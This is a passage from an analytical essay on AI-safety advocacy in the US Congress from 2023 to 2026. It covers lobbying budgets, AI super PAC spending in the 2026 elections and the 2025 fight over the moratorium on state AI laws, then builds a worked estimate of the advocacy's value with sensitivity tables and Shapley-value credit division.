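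Only five of the 29 were on Roe's January list: Foster, Lieu, Beyer, Moran and Brad Sherman. The other 24 could be new converts or members whom Roe's models missed. The members also hold very different positions. Casar wants to ban superintelligence, while Whitesides says Congress doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and "banning AI altogether". Joining is therefore good evidence that a member cares about AI safety but weak evidence of what they would vote for.

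### Resistance in the autumn

Many members were unmoved. One senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab by the AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave the suspicion some basis. A warning from inside a company may persuade some members because the speaker knows the technology and put off others because the speaker's employer could profit.

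President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, and four days later he called the idea a "HOAX". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to that word but still wanted regulation to start with the industry. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post.

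Johnson said the companies could "self-police" and rejected an emergency session. He then cancelled the House's last day of votes, starting the recess a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Neither chamber voted on a frontier bill before the election. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined AI package, Saxena reported.

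## Counting the costs in money, opposition and preemption

Safety advocates' work in Washington took money and staff time. Critics think the bigger problems are that it provoked the AI industry and encouraged Congress to override stronger state laws. The advocates' best claim to have blocked something comes from the 2025 fight over state laws.

### What federal advocacy cost

Groups that lobby Congress file quarterly lobbying reports and annual tax returns. The reports cover contacts with officials and the preparation for them, while the returns cover a group's whole budget and appear much later. Combining the two would distort yearly totals of the safety groups' spending, because a group that mostly does research will report far more spending in its tax return than in its lobbying reports.

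The Center for AI Policy is the easiest group to examine because its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published its budget and results in May 2025 while appealing for donations. The group needed about $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it for staff. By his figure, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, 15 times as much. The comparison is rough because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI and the group's budget also paid for events and research.

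Four volunteers with no political experience started the group in June 2023, and much of that team soon quit. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including two lobbyists responsible for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

Green-Lowe counts 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, or about 53 a quarter. He also writes that staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. Fifty-three meetings would reach only one office in ten, so this could be true only if few offices had such a person or the pace was much faster by the end. The group had six staff on average. At $160,000 a year each, it spent about $1.8 million over the period, or about $4,500 per meeting if we count all of that spending toward the meetings.

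His most important claim is that three senior members' offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power. He doesn't name the members because doing so would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't compare the drafts. None of the three bills passed.

The group also submitted fifteen proposals for the defence and spending bills by May 2025, two months before the armed services committees approved their drafts of the defence bill. The group could therefore have been a source for the Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, though Green-Lowe doesn't describe the proposals and nothing else connects the group to the committee.

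The group's funding fell by more than half in 2025, and by May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month. Eight funders had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest donors to AI safety work. Green-Lowe reports that some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective approach, and some had heard from third parties that the group wasn't worth funding. He thinks they were wrong, but he was asking for money at the time. Many of the funders shared his aims, so their refusals are some evidence against his account of the results.

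The group closed later that year. Green-Lowe had planned to have proposals and relationships ready for a "warning shot", because he thought advocates had wasted the alarm of spring 2023 by having neither. The warning shot came in July 2026, about a year after the group closed.

### Did the advocates provoke the industry?

Leading the Future, the industry's main political committee, is a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers away from AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

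The timing doesn't suggest that federal safety advocacy was the main cause. The Center for AI Policy was already running out of money when the network launched, and Congress had no frontier bill close to passing. The industry had just lost the July 2025 vote on state AI laws. It also had a model to copy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the network's approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties.

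The industry would probably have organised anyway. If advocates did provoke it, they more likely did so in the states, where they had helped write frontier laws. Leading the Future's biggest target was Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's law.

Months after Leading the Future launched, a rival network called Public First formed in response, to elect candidates who favour stricter regulation. Public First is only partly a safety group by the definition used here. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded it, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money didn't go to elections.

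### Spending in the 2026 elections

The spending figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
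| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate shows little, because it gave widely to candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure, more than $4.1 million, backed Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost. Those losses don't show that the money backfired, since Republicans were losing across the country.

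Bores lost his June primary although his supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents. His defeat didn't stop dozens of members of Congress from calling for urgent action on AI three months later. The defeat also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

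Money didn't reliably change candidates' views either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Public First's money probably mattered most in close primaries such as Representative Valerie Foushee's in North Carolina, though she might have won without it. Public First also backed two winning House candidates who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel. The $15 million it spent on Bores would have funded the Center for AI Policy for more than nine years.

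### How a weak federal law could do harm

A federal safety law can leave people less protected than no federal law if it overrides stronger state laws. Sponsors who need industry or Republican support can offer to override state laws in exchange for federal duties, and negotiations could then weaken the duties but keep the override. The FRONTIER Act as introduced carried this risk, even though it included the kinds of audits and incident reports advocates had requested.

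The 2025 moratorium offered no federal safety standard in exchange, so it can't have been a bargain that grew out of the advocates' requests. State lawmaking explains it better.

### The 2025 moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans advanced a ten-year pause in the budget bill. It threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals in California alone, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). The pause was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so Cruz tied the pause to federal broadband subsidies, and a state might have kept its laws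 by giving up the money.

The Teamsters union, the civil-rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals opposed the moratorium, as did many Republican governors and state officials. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged listeners of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

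The Senate had 47 Democrats and allied independents, so opponents needed four Republicans to strike the moratorium. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn had all publicly opposed it. Blackburn then agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses. Without her, the opponents had 50 known votes, and a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. Other Republicans may have opposed it privately, so hers may not have been the deciding vote.

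She abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours. In a floor speech quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she said the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", citing its failure to pass online privacy protections. She and Maria Cantwell offered the amendment that removed the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July, during a 27-hour voting session.

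Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis voted against it. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which favoured the moratorium, argues that the tally shows an agreement to drop the subject for the sake of the wider bill. That is probably right, so of the 99 votes for the amendment, only Blackburn's needs further explanation.

### How much credit safety advocates deserve

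The moratorium had enough support to be a real threat, but the evidence that safety advocates changed any member's position is thin.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has the best claim to credit for defeating the moratorium. According to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, it helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators against the measure, gathered over 25,000 petitions and held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers. These are the group's own figures. The petitions average only about 500 a state, but Republican state lawmakers were well placed to influence Republican senators.

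The group was also in touch with Hawley. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, MacKenzie recalls that Hawley was "pretty unequivocal" about killing the proposal, which suggests that he already opposed it before the group contacted him.

Others have a stronger claim to credit for Blackburn's reversal. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a LessWrong post, reports Grace Chong's claim that Bannon's show, *War Room*, played a key role in persuading Blackburn. Blackburn was also a longtime sponsor of children's online safety bills. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) points to its own members' calls to senators.

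Cruz blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He didn't name safety groups, but he also left out the Republican governors, who plainly mattered, so his list is weak evidence of who mattered.

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Cruz tried again to preempt state AI laws that autumn, this time through the defence bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language, but negotiators left it out in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits a coalition of child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the right, AI safety advocates and the left. More than 290 state lawmakers also wrote to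 Congress opposing the measure, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*.

With so many opponents, both measures would probably have failed even without safety advocates. A reasonable guess is that safety groups raised the chance of stopping each one by five to ten percentage points. That estimate should be higher if Blackburn's or Hawley's staff say a safety group changed their plans.

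Even a small contribution to blocking the moratorium could be valuable, because the moratorium would have covered California's SB 53, which became law three months after the Senate vote. The FRONTIER Act's drafters later copied parts of SB 53. Opponents of state regulation would count blocking the moratorium as a cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

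### Later attempts

After the defeats in Congress, the administration turned to measures that didn't need a vote. The table draws on two Broadband Breakfast articles, including *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force; Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on suits against it |
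| 12 February 2026 | White House letter opposing a Utah frontier bill | The bill failed, but its sponsor plans to bring it back |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not a statute |
| June 2026 | Three-year override in a House draft | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal stating that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal in late November |

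Blocking preemption in Congress therefore only partly protected state laws. Neither Colorado nor Utah had lost a court case, but Colorado's replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the privacy group EPIC. The White House intervened on the Utah bill after it had cleared a House committee without dissent.

Congress looked less likely to preempt state AI laws after the November 2026 elections, because Democrats were about to take both chambers and Trahan's rewrite would preserve stronger state laws.

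### Did extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Some groups that criticised the Senate forums thought talk of catastrophe was distracting Congress from the harms AI already causes. Their objection looks stronger for September 2026, because extreme risk dominated members' statements that month.

Most of the earlier evidence suggests the opposite. Safety advocates made up around 1% of known witnesses at AI hearings in 2023 and 2025, and the main AI law Congress passed in 2025 dealt with sexual images. Green-Lowe complains that the words "existential" and "alignment" appear in the Senate and House reports only in two footnotes dismissing the risk. His word search overstates the neglect, because the senators also discussed "doomsday scenarios" and AGI, but catastrophic risk still does not seem to have taken over the agenda.

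The two camps also helped each other. The Center for AI Policy held panels on AI in music and education to meet congressional staff, and Carson opposed the moratorium, arguing that it would halt laws protecting children and artists. Comparing the number of hearings on discrimination and surveillance before and after September 2026 would be a better test of the objection than either side's complaints.

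### What the money could have done in the states

Green-Lowe argues for working on Congress instead of state legislatures because Congress can override the states, rarely repeals its own laws and is better able to stand up to rich companies. He notes that Meta's lobbying budget exceeded the $20 million budget of the civil division of California's justice department.

Events since then have mostly favoured the states. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or 12%. Many were minor, but three states now have frontier laws, while Congress has passed none. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA, an industry group, had asked for a veto. Two lobbyists could cover California's 120 legislators far more thoroughly than all of Congress.

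State AI laws still need defending in Washington, since the moratorium proposed in 2025 could have made them unenforceable. But that defence relied heavily on state lawmakers, so advocates who had spent more time in state capitals might have been better placed to organise it. Moving most of the Center for AI Policy's $1.6 million a year to the states, while keeping a lobbyist or two in Washington, would probably have achieved more by 2026.

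The main argument against such a shift is that some duties may need a national law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's bill, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

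## A worked estimate of the value

Safety advocates' work in Congress from 2023 to 2026 cost money and carried risks, and most of what it achieved was small changes in the odds of things that may still happen. This estimate puts the costs, risks and achievements in dollars so they can be compared. Nearly all the inputs below are invented, so the result matters less than how much it changes when the inputs change.

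### The formula

For each way the work could have done good, multiply the change in probability that the advocates caused by what the outcome is worth. Add these products together. Then add the number of months by which the advocates brought a law forward, times the worth of a month, and subtract the costs and harms. In symbols:

V = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × Wᵢ + M × w − C − H

- **V** is the net value of the work.
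- **pᵢ** is the probability of outcome *i* given the work that the advocates did, and **qᵢ** is the probability if they had done nothing. Other people would have reacted to their absence, so qᵢ has to allow for another group filling the gap.
- **Wᵢ** is what the outcome is worth to the public, after subtracting what it costs companies to comply.
- **M** is the expected number of months of earlier enactment, counting only the cases where a law would have passed anyway. **w** is the worth of one month.
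- **C** is the money and staff time, valued at what they could have achieved elsewhere.
- **H** is the expected damage from bad outcomes that the work made more likely.

Provoking the industry could lower the chance of a law. That effect belongs in pᵢ, and including it in H as well would subtract it twice.

### A central case

Suppose a federal law with duties like those in the FRONTIER Act is 30% likely by the end of 2028 given safety advocates' work from 2023 to 2026, and would have been 26% likely without that work. Thirty per cent is generous, since the lobbying study found that policy changed in three of 18 cases when a president defended existing policy, but the estimate allows for the Democratic majorities and the summer's break-ins.

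The value of such a law is the hardest input to estimate. American regulators value a life saved at around $10 million, so a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would cost about $1 trillion. If the law cut the chance of such a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point over ten years, it would be worth $1 billion. The four points are worth 0.04 × $1 billion, or $40 million.

The advocates may also have improved a law that would have passed without them. Assume they added 20 percentage points to the chance that it contains a strong provision, such as a duty to fix the faults that auditors find, and that the provision adds $100 million to the law's value. This gain applies only in the 26% of cases where a law passes regardless, because the $40 million already includes the full value of a law that passes because of the advocates. The gain is 0.26 × 0.20 × $100 million, or $5.2 million.

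Safety advocates may have helped block a weak override of state laws. Suppose they raised the chance of blocking it by five percentage points, the low end of the plausible range for the 2025 moratorium. If keeping the state laws was worth $200 million, their influence adds $10 million to the estimate.

Finally, assume that where a law would pass anyway, the work brings it forward by three months. The expected speedup is 0.26 × 3, or 0.78 months. A law worth $1 billion over 120 months is worth about $8.3 million a month, so the speedup is worth $6.5 million.

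Assume the safety groups' federal work cost $30 million over the four years, excluding election spending. Assume also that pressing for a federal law raised the chance of a bad bargain, in which Congress trades away state laws for weak federal duties, by two percentage points. If that bargain would do $200 million of harm, the expected harm is $4 million. Subtracting the cost and the expected harm from the benefits leaves a net value of $27.7 million.

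| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a law by the end of 2028, with and without the work | 30%, 29.5% | 30%, 26% | 30%, 20% |
| Added chance of a strong provision | 5 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Added chance of blocking a weak override | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |
| Months of earlier enactment | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Added chance of a bad bargain | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
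| Cost | $60 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| **Net value** | **−$61.5 million** | **$27.7 million** | **$116 million** |

All three versions use the same dollar values, but a modest shift in opinion about the weights changes the result from a gain to a loss. Weights of 40%, 45% and 15% give the work an expected value of about $5 million, while weights of 50%, 40% and 10% give an expected loss of about $8 million.

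Assuming that AI laws matter more doesn't always make the advocates' work look better. In the pessimistic version, the expected harm ($10 million) exceeds the total benefits ($8.5 million), so a reader who thinks AI laws matter ten times as much should be more worried about the work.

### Which inputs move the answer

The next table changes one input at a time from the central case and leaves the others alone.

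| Input and range | Net value, in millions | Evidence that would improve it | Evidence that would worsen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth of a law, $100 million to $10 billion (other worths in proportion) | −$24 to $547 | Auditors in Illinois find dangers that companies had missed | Companies meet every duty before it takes effect |
| Chance of a law without the work, 29.5% to 20% | −$6 to $85 | Congress passes a bill whose early drafts contain advocates' edits | Sponsors' emails show they began after the July break-ins |
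| Cost, $60 million to $20 million | −$2 to $38 | Low totals in the groups' tax returns | High totals, or good projects that lost staff to Washington |
| Blocking an override, 1 to 10 points | $20 to $38 | Blackburn's staff say a safety group changed her mind | Her staff name only child-safety groups and Bannon's show |
| Earlier enactment, 0 to 6 months | $21 to $34 | A committee schedules a markup around a text that was already waiting | Staff start again from a blank page |
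| Strong provision, 5 to 40 points | $24 to $33 | SB 1047's reporting language survives into a statute | Negotiators strike it out |
| Bad bargain, 5 points to 1 point | $22 to $30 | Congress leaves stronger state laws alone | A 2027 deal overrides them in return for weak duties |

The estimate depends most on how much a law is worth. In the central case, the work breaks even if a law is worth about $520 million. People who think AI could kill everyone will value a law far above that, since cutting that risk by one in a million would be worth more than $3 billion in American lives alone. But anyone who thinks the risk is imaginary will give a law a negative value because of the compliance costs.

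The difference between the two probabilities matters much more than their level. If a law has a 10% chance of passing with the work and a 6% chance without it, the total is still $18.7 million.

The estimate also depends on how long Congress would otherwise have gone without the law. The central case credits the advocates with ten years of benefits in the 4% of scenarios where they made the difference. If Congress would have passed a similar law two years later without them, they should be credited with only two years of benefits. The $40 million benefit then falls to $8 million, and the total becomes a loss of $4.3 million.

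Grantmakers have usually assumed a short delay of this kind. They typically treat a policy win as worth about five extra years, according to an economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff. The post also quotes an estimate by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge that the Clean Air Task Force, a climate group, brought regulation of American coal plants forward by 18 months. To test the assumption, zdgroff collected more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

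On that evidence, five years is far too short for a referendum. Acts of Congress may be different, and zdgroff thinks a weaker version of a failed federal bill may well pass eventually. A law on frontier models could also become obsolete within a few years as the technology changes. Ten years is a compromise between these considerations, but a poor one if Congress will act after the next serious incident regardless of what happens before it.

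The example leaves out chips. If safety-minded research raised the chance of a Chip Security Act with location verification by 20 percentage points, and that clause is worth $50 million, the total rises by $10 million. An advocate who wants all frontier development to stop might value the clause differently.

### Dividing the credit

The four points measure counterfactual value, the difference between the world with the advocates and the world without them. Other people can make the same claim about the same law, and the claims can add up to more or less than the whole, as they can when one hearing has several causes.

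In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) prefers the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing credit. An actor's share is the average amount the total rises when that actor joins, taken over every order in which the actors could have joined the effort. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody gains by arriving late.

This estimate assumes a law worth $12 million and three actors: safety advocates, a senator who sponsors the bill and company employees who warn the public. In one version, passing the law requires all three, and in another it requires the senator and at least one of the others.

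The three can join in six possible orders. When the senator comes first, whoever comes second secures the law, which is the advocates in one order and the employees in the other. In the remaining four orders, the senator joins after at least one of the others and secures the law. The senator therefore gets four-sixths of the $12 million, and the advocates and employees get one-sixth each.

| Rule | Law needs all three (advocates / senator / employees) | Law needs the senator and either other (advocates / senator / employees) |
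| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 12 / 12 / 12 | 0 / 12 / 0 |
| Equal shares | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Shapley value | 4 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 8 / 2 |
| Last necessary actor, if they joined in the order senator, employees, advocates | 12 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 12 |

When all three groups are necessary to pass the law, each can claim its full $12 million value, so their counterfactual claims total $36 million. Three donors who each relied on their own group's claim could together spend far more than the law was worth. Giving all the credit to the last necessary group to act avoids this, but the result then depends on the order in which the groups acted, so the advocates get all the credit in one column and none in the other for the same work.

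The total in the central estimate depends heavily on the rule used to divide credit. Suppose the $40 million gain required the advocates, a sponsor and company employees. Equal shares and the Shapley value both credit the advocates with $13.3 million, which reduces the total from $27.7 million to about $1 million. If the rule credits only the last necessary actor, and that was someone else, the advocates get nothing for that gain and the total is a loss of $12.3 million.

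The Shapley value depends on how finely we divide the actors, which is a weakness here. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise the share to 35%. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Congress is much easier to split up than the state government, and counting two committee chairs, two party leaders and the president separately would leave the advocates with very little credit.

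The Shapley value can also mislead a donor. Suppose a campaign worth $12 million needs only one funder, and another funder is certain to pay. The Shapley value of the donor's contribution is $6 million, which is more than the value of a $4 million campaign that nobody else will support. But the donor adds nothing by joining the first campaign and $4 million by backing the second. The counterfactual figure is therefore the right one for deciding where to give next, provided the donor has checked what others will do. The Shapley value suits questions about past credit, such as how much credit for a law each of several groups may claim in its annual report.

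### What others have estimated

Funders have used estimates like this for years. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, Nathan Huttner and two colleagues describe a method used by their consultancy, Redstone Strategy Group. Evaluators score nine conditions from 1 to 5, such as an open policy window, a feasible solution and powerful champions inside government. They average the scores to estimate the chances that a proposal gets onto the agenda, that officials adopt it and that they carry it out, then multiply the three to get the chance of success. They do this with and without the campaign, multiply the difference by the policy's benefit and divide by the campaign's cost.

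Gains in Congress tend to be small because the chances at each step are multiplied together. If a proposal has an 80% chance of reaching the agenda and a 60% chance of proper implementation, a campaign that lifts the chance of adoption from 40% to 50% raises the overall chance of success only from 19.2% to 24%.

The article's own figures are much larger. The Western Energy Project, which wanted to limit oil shale leasing on public land, put its chances of success at about one in five without its campaign and one in two with it. Huttner and colleagues estimate that conservation groups contributed around 60% to a 2009 law protecting part of Wyoming from drilling. These campaigns had narrower aims than a frontier AI law, and the estimates came from the campaigners, their funders or their consultants. According to the article, such estimates "generally have large margins of error".

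Research on lobbying in Congress finds smaller effects. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment but very valuable returns* (Kang 2015) tracked 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007 and 2008. It tracked individual policies rather than whole bills, so the data include provisions that moved from a failed bill into one that passed. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. If no one else lobbied, a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points.

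At that price, four points would cost at least $10 million, so the assumed gain is possible for $30 million. But the industry was lobbying too. Using Kang's average instead of four points turns the central estimate into a loss of about $10 million. The companies Kang studied still earned average returns of 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much to them. Kang also warns that the study doesn't measure how lobbyists affect which policies Congress considers, which is where safety advocates have their best claim to influence.

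Economists have also applied the formula to a failed bill, the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 but not the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, used share prices to work out which companies investors expected to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with each company's lobbying spending. They calculated that lobbying cut the chance of enactment by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. This implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion.

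Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to benefit. The estimated four-point gain for a frontier law could therefore be too high if the advocates' work brought more opponents to Washington.

The closest published estimate on AI concerns an election. In October 2025 Neyman, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated what a donation to Bores's campaign for Congress would achieve:

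1. Bores had a 1.6% chance of losing his primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and each extra vote cost about $300. So $300,000 would buy 1.6 points, or about $190,000 a point.
2. Money given on the first day of the campaign was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because it showed strength early. Allowing 10% for a hostile response from the industry's super PAC, a point cost about $85,000.
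3. Wise rather than unwise government decisions on AI would change the chance of an existential catastrophe by 5 points. Congress accounted for 10% of those decisions, and Bores would make Congress 2% better. Doubling this for the offices he might later hold gives a reduction of one in 5,000 if he won.

A commenter on a later post, *Epistemic spot check*, converted these figures into $4 million to $5 million for each one-in-10,000 cut in the risk. The commenter had seen $100 million used as the bar for a good bet.

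Bores lost in June 2026, by 35% to 39% with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. One loss is weak evidence about Neyman's forecast, which gave Bores only a 20% chance of winning. The later spending is a better test of the price per point. By Neyman's multipliers, money given in 2026 would buy a point for about $212,000. Pro-safety super PACs spent more than $16 million supporting Bores, by Transformer's account, which should have added at least 75 points but clearly didn't. Neyman's estimate was for the first dollars spent, which buy far more than the last ones, and much of the later money only offset spending by Bores's opponents.

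An honest estimate of activism's value can span a wide range. Giving Green, which evaluates climate charities, estimated that climate activism removes a ton of carbon dioxide for $0.15. Its best case was $0.07 per ton, and in its worst case activism added a ton for every $1.04 spent.

### Common errors

Blocking the 2025 moratorium saved California's SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's drafters copied SB 53's rules on safety frameworks. Crediting the advocates with both saving SB 53 and improving the federal text partly counts the same rules twice, because the drafters would have had less to copy if the moratorium had passed. A federal law that replaced SB 53 would also end the benefit of having saved it, so the two benefits can't both count for the same years.

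Counting only successes inflates the estimated change in probability. The one finished campaign that Huttner and colleagues describe in detail succeeded, while Kang's data include every energy policy that members introduced, most of which failed. The cost of the advocates' work likewise has to include failures, such as the Center for AI Policy's model law, as well as efforts that had visible results.

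The sum should not count hearings and meetings as benefits. The Center for AI Policy's meetings with congressional offices cost about $4,500 each, and they had value only if they made a law, a better text or a blocked override more likely. The sum already counts those outcomes.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, think that evaluating advocacy depends on trained judgment, and that cause and effect in politics are too unclear for anyone to assess a single project. They warn that interim wins can mislead, because a small law may satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or may alert opponents. They advise funders to support a range of projects, judge them together over a long period and look at whether an organisation can adapt when events change. On this view, the estimate of "four points" is an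 intuition expressed as a number.

Much of this is right, and nobody can observe the 26%. But a donor who relies on trained judgment is still guessing how much difference a group makes, without writing the guess down. Huttner and colleagues reply that advocates' intuition is least reliable in politics, because people learn to judge well only when events follow regular patterns and they get a lot of practice. An advocate who has just won with a publicity campaign will tend to overrate publicity.

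A stated guess can also be criticised, as Neyman's was. *Epistemic spot check* rebuilt Neyman's model with ranges in place of single numbers. It agreed with the model's structure but estimated the cost of a point at $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. The cost per vote mattered most, and five to ten hours of research could have narrowed it. Two other inputs, the bonus for early money and the allowance for the industry's response, were "completely made up". The rebuilt model stopped at the election result because what Bores would do in Congress was much harder to estimate.

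Nobody could have checked a claim that Bores "would be great for AI safety" in this way. But readers may trust a precise figure more than its inputs justify, and a funder who remembers only the $27.7 million would have been better off without the calculation. Quoting the range from −$61.5 million to $116 million, along with the assumptions, makes that mistake less likely.
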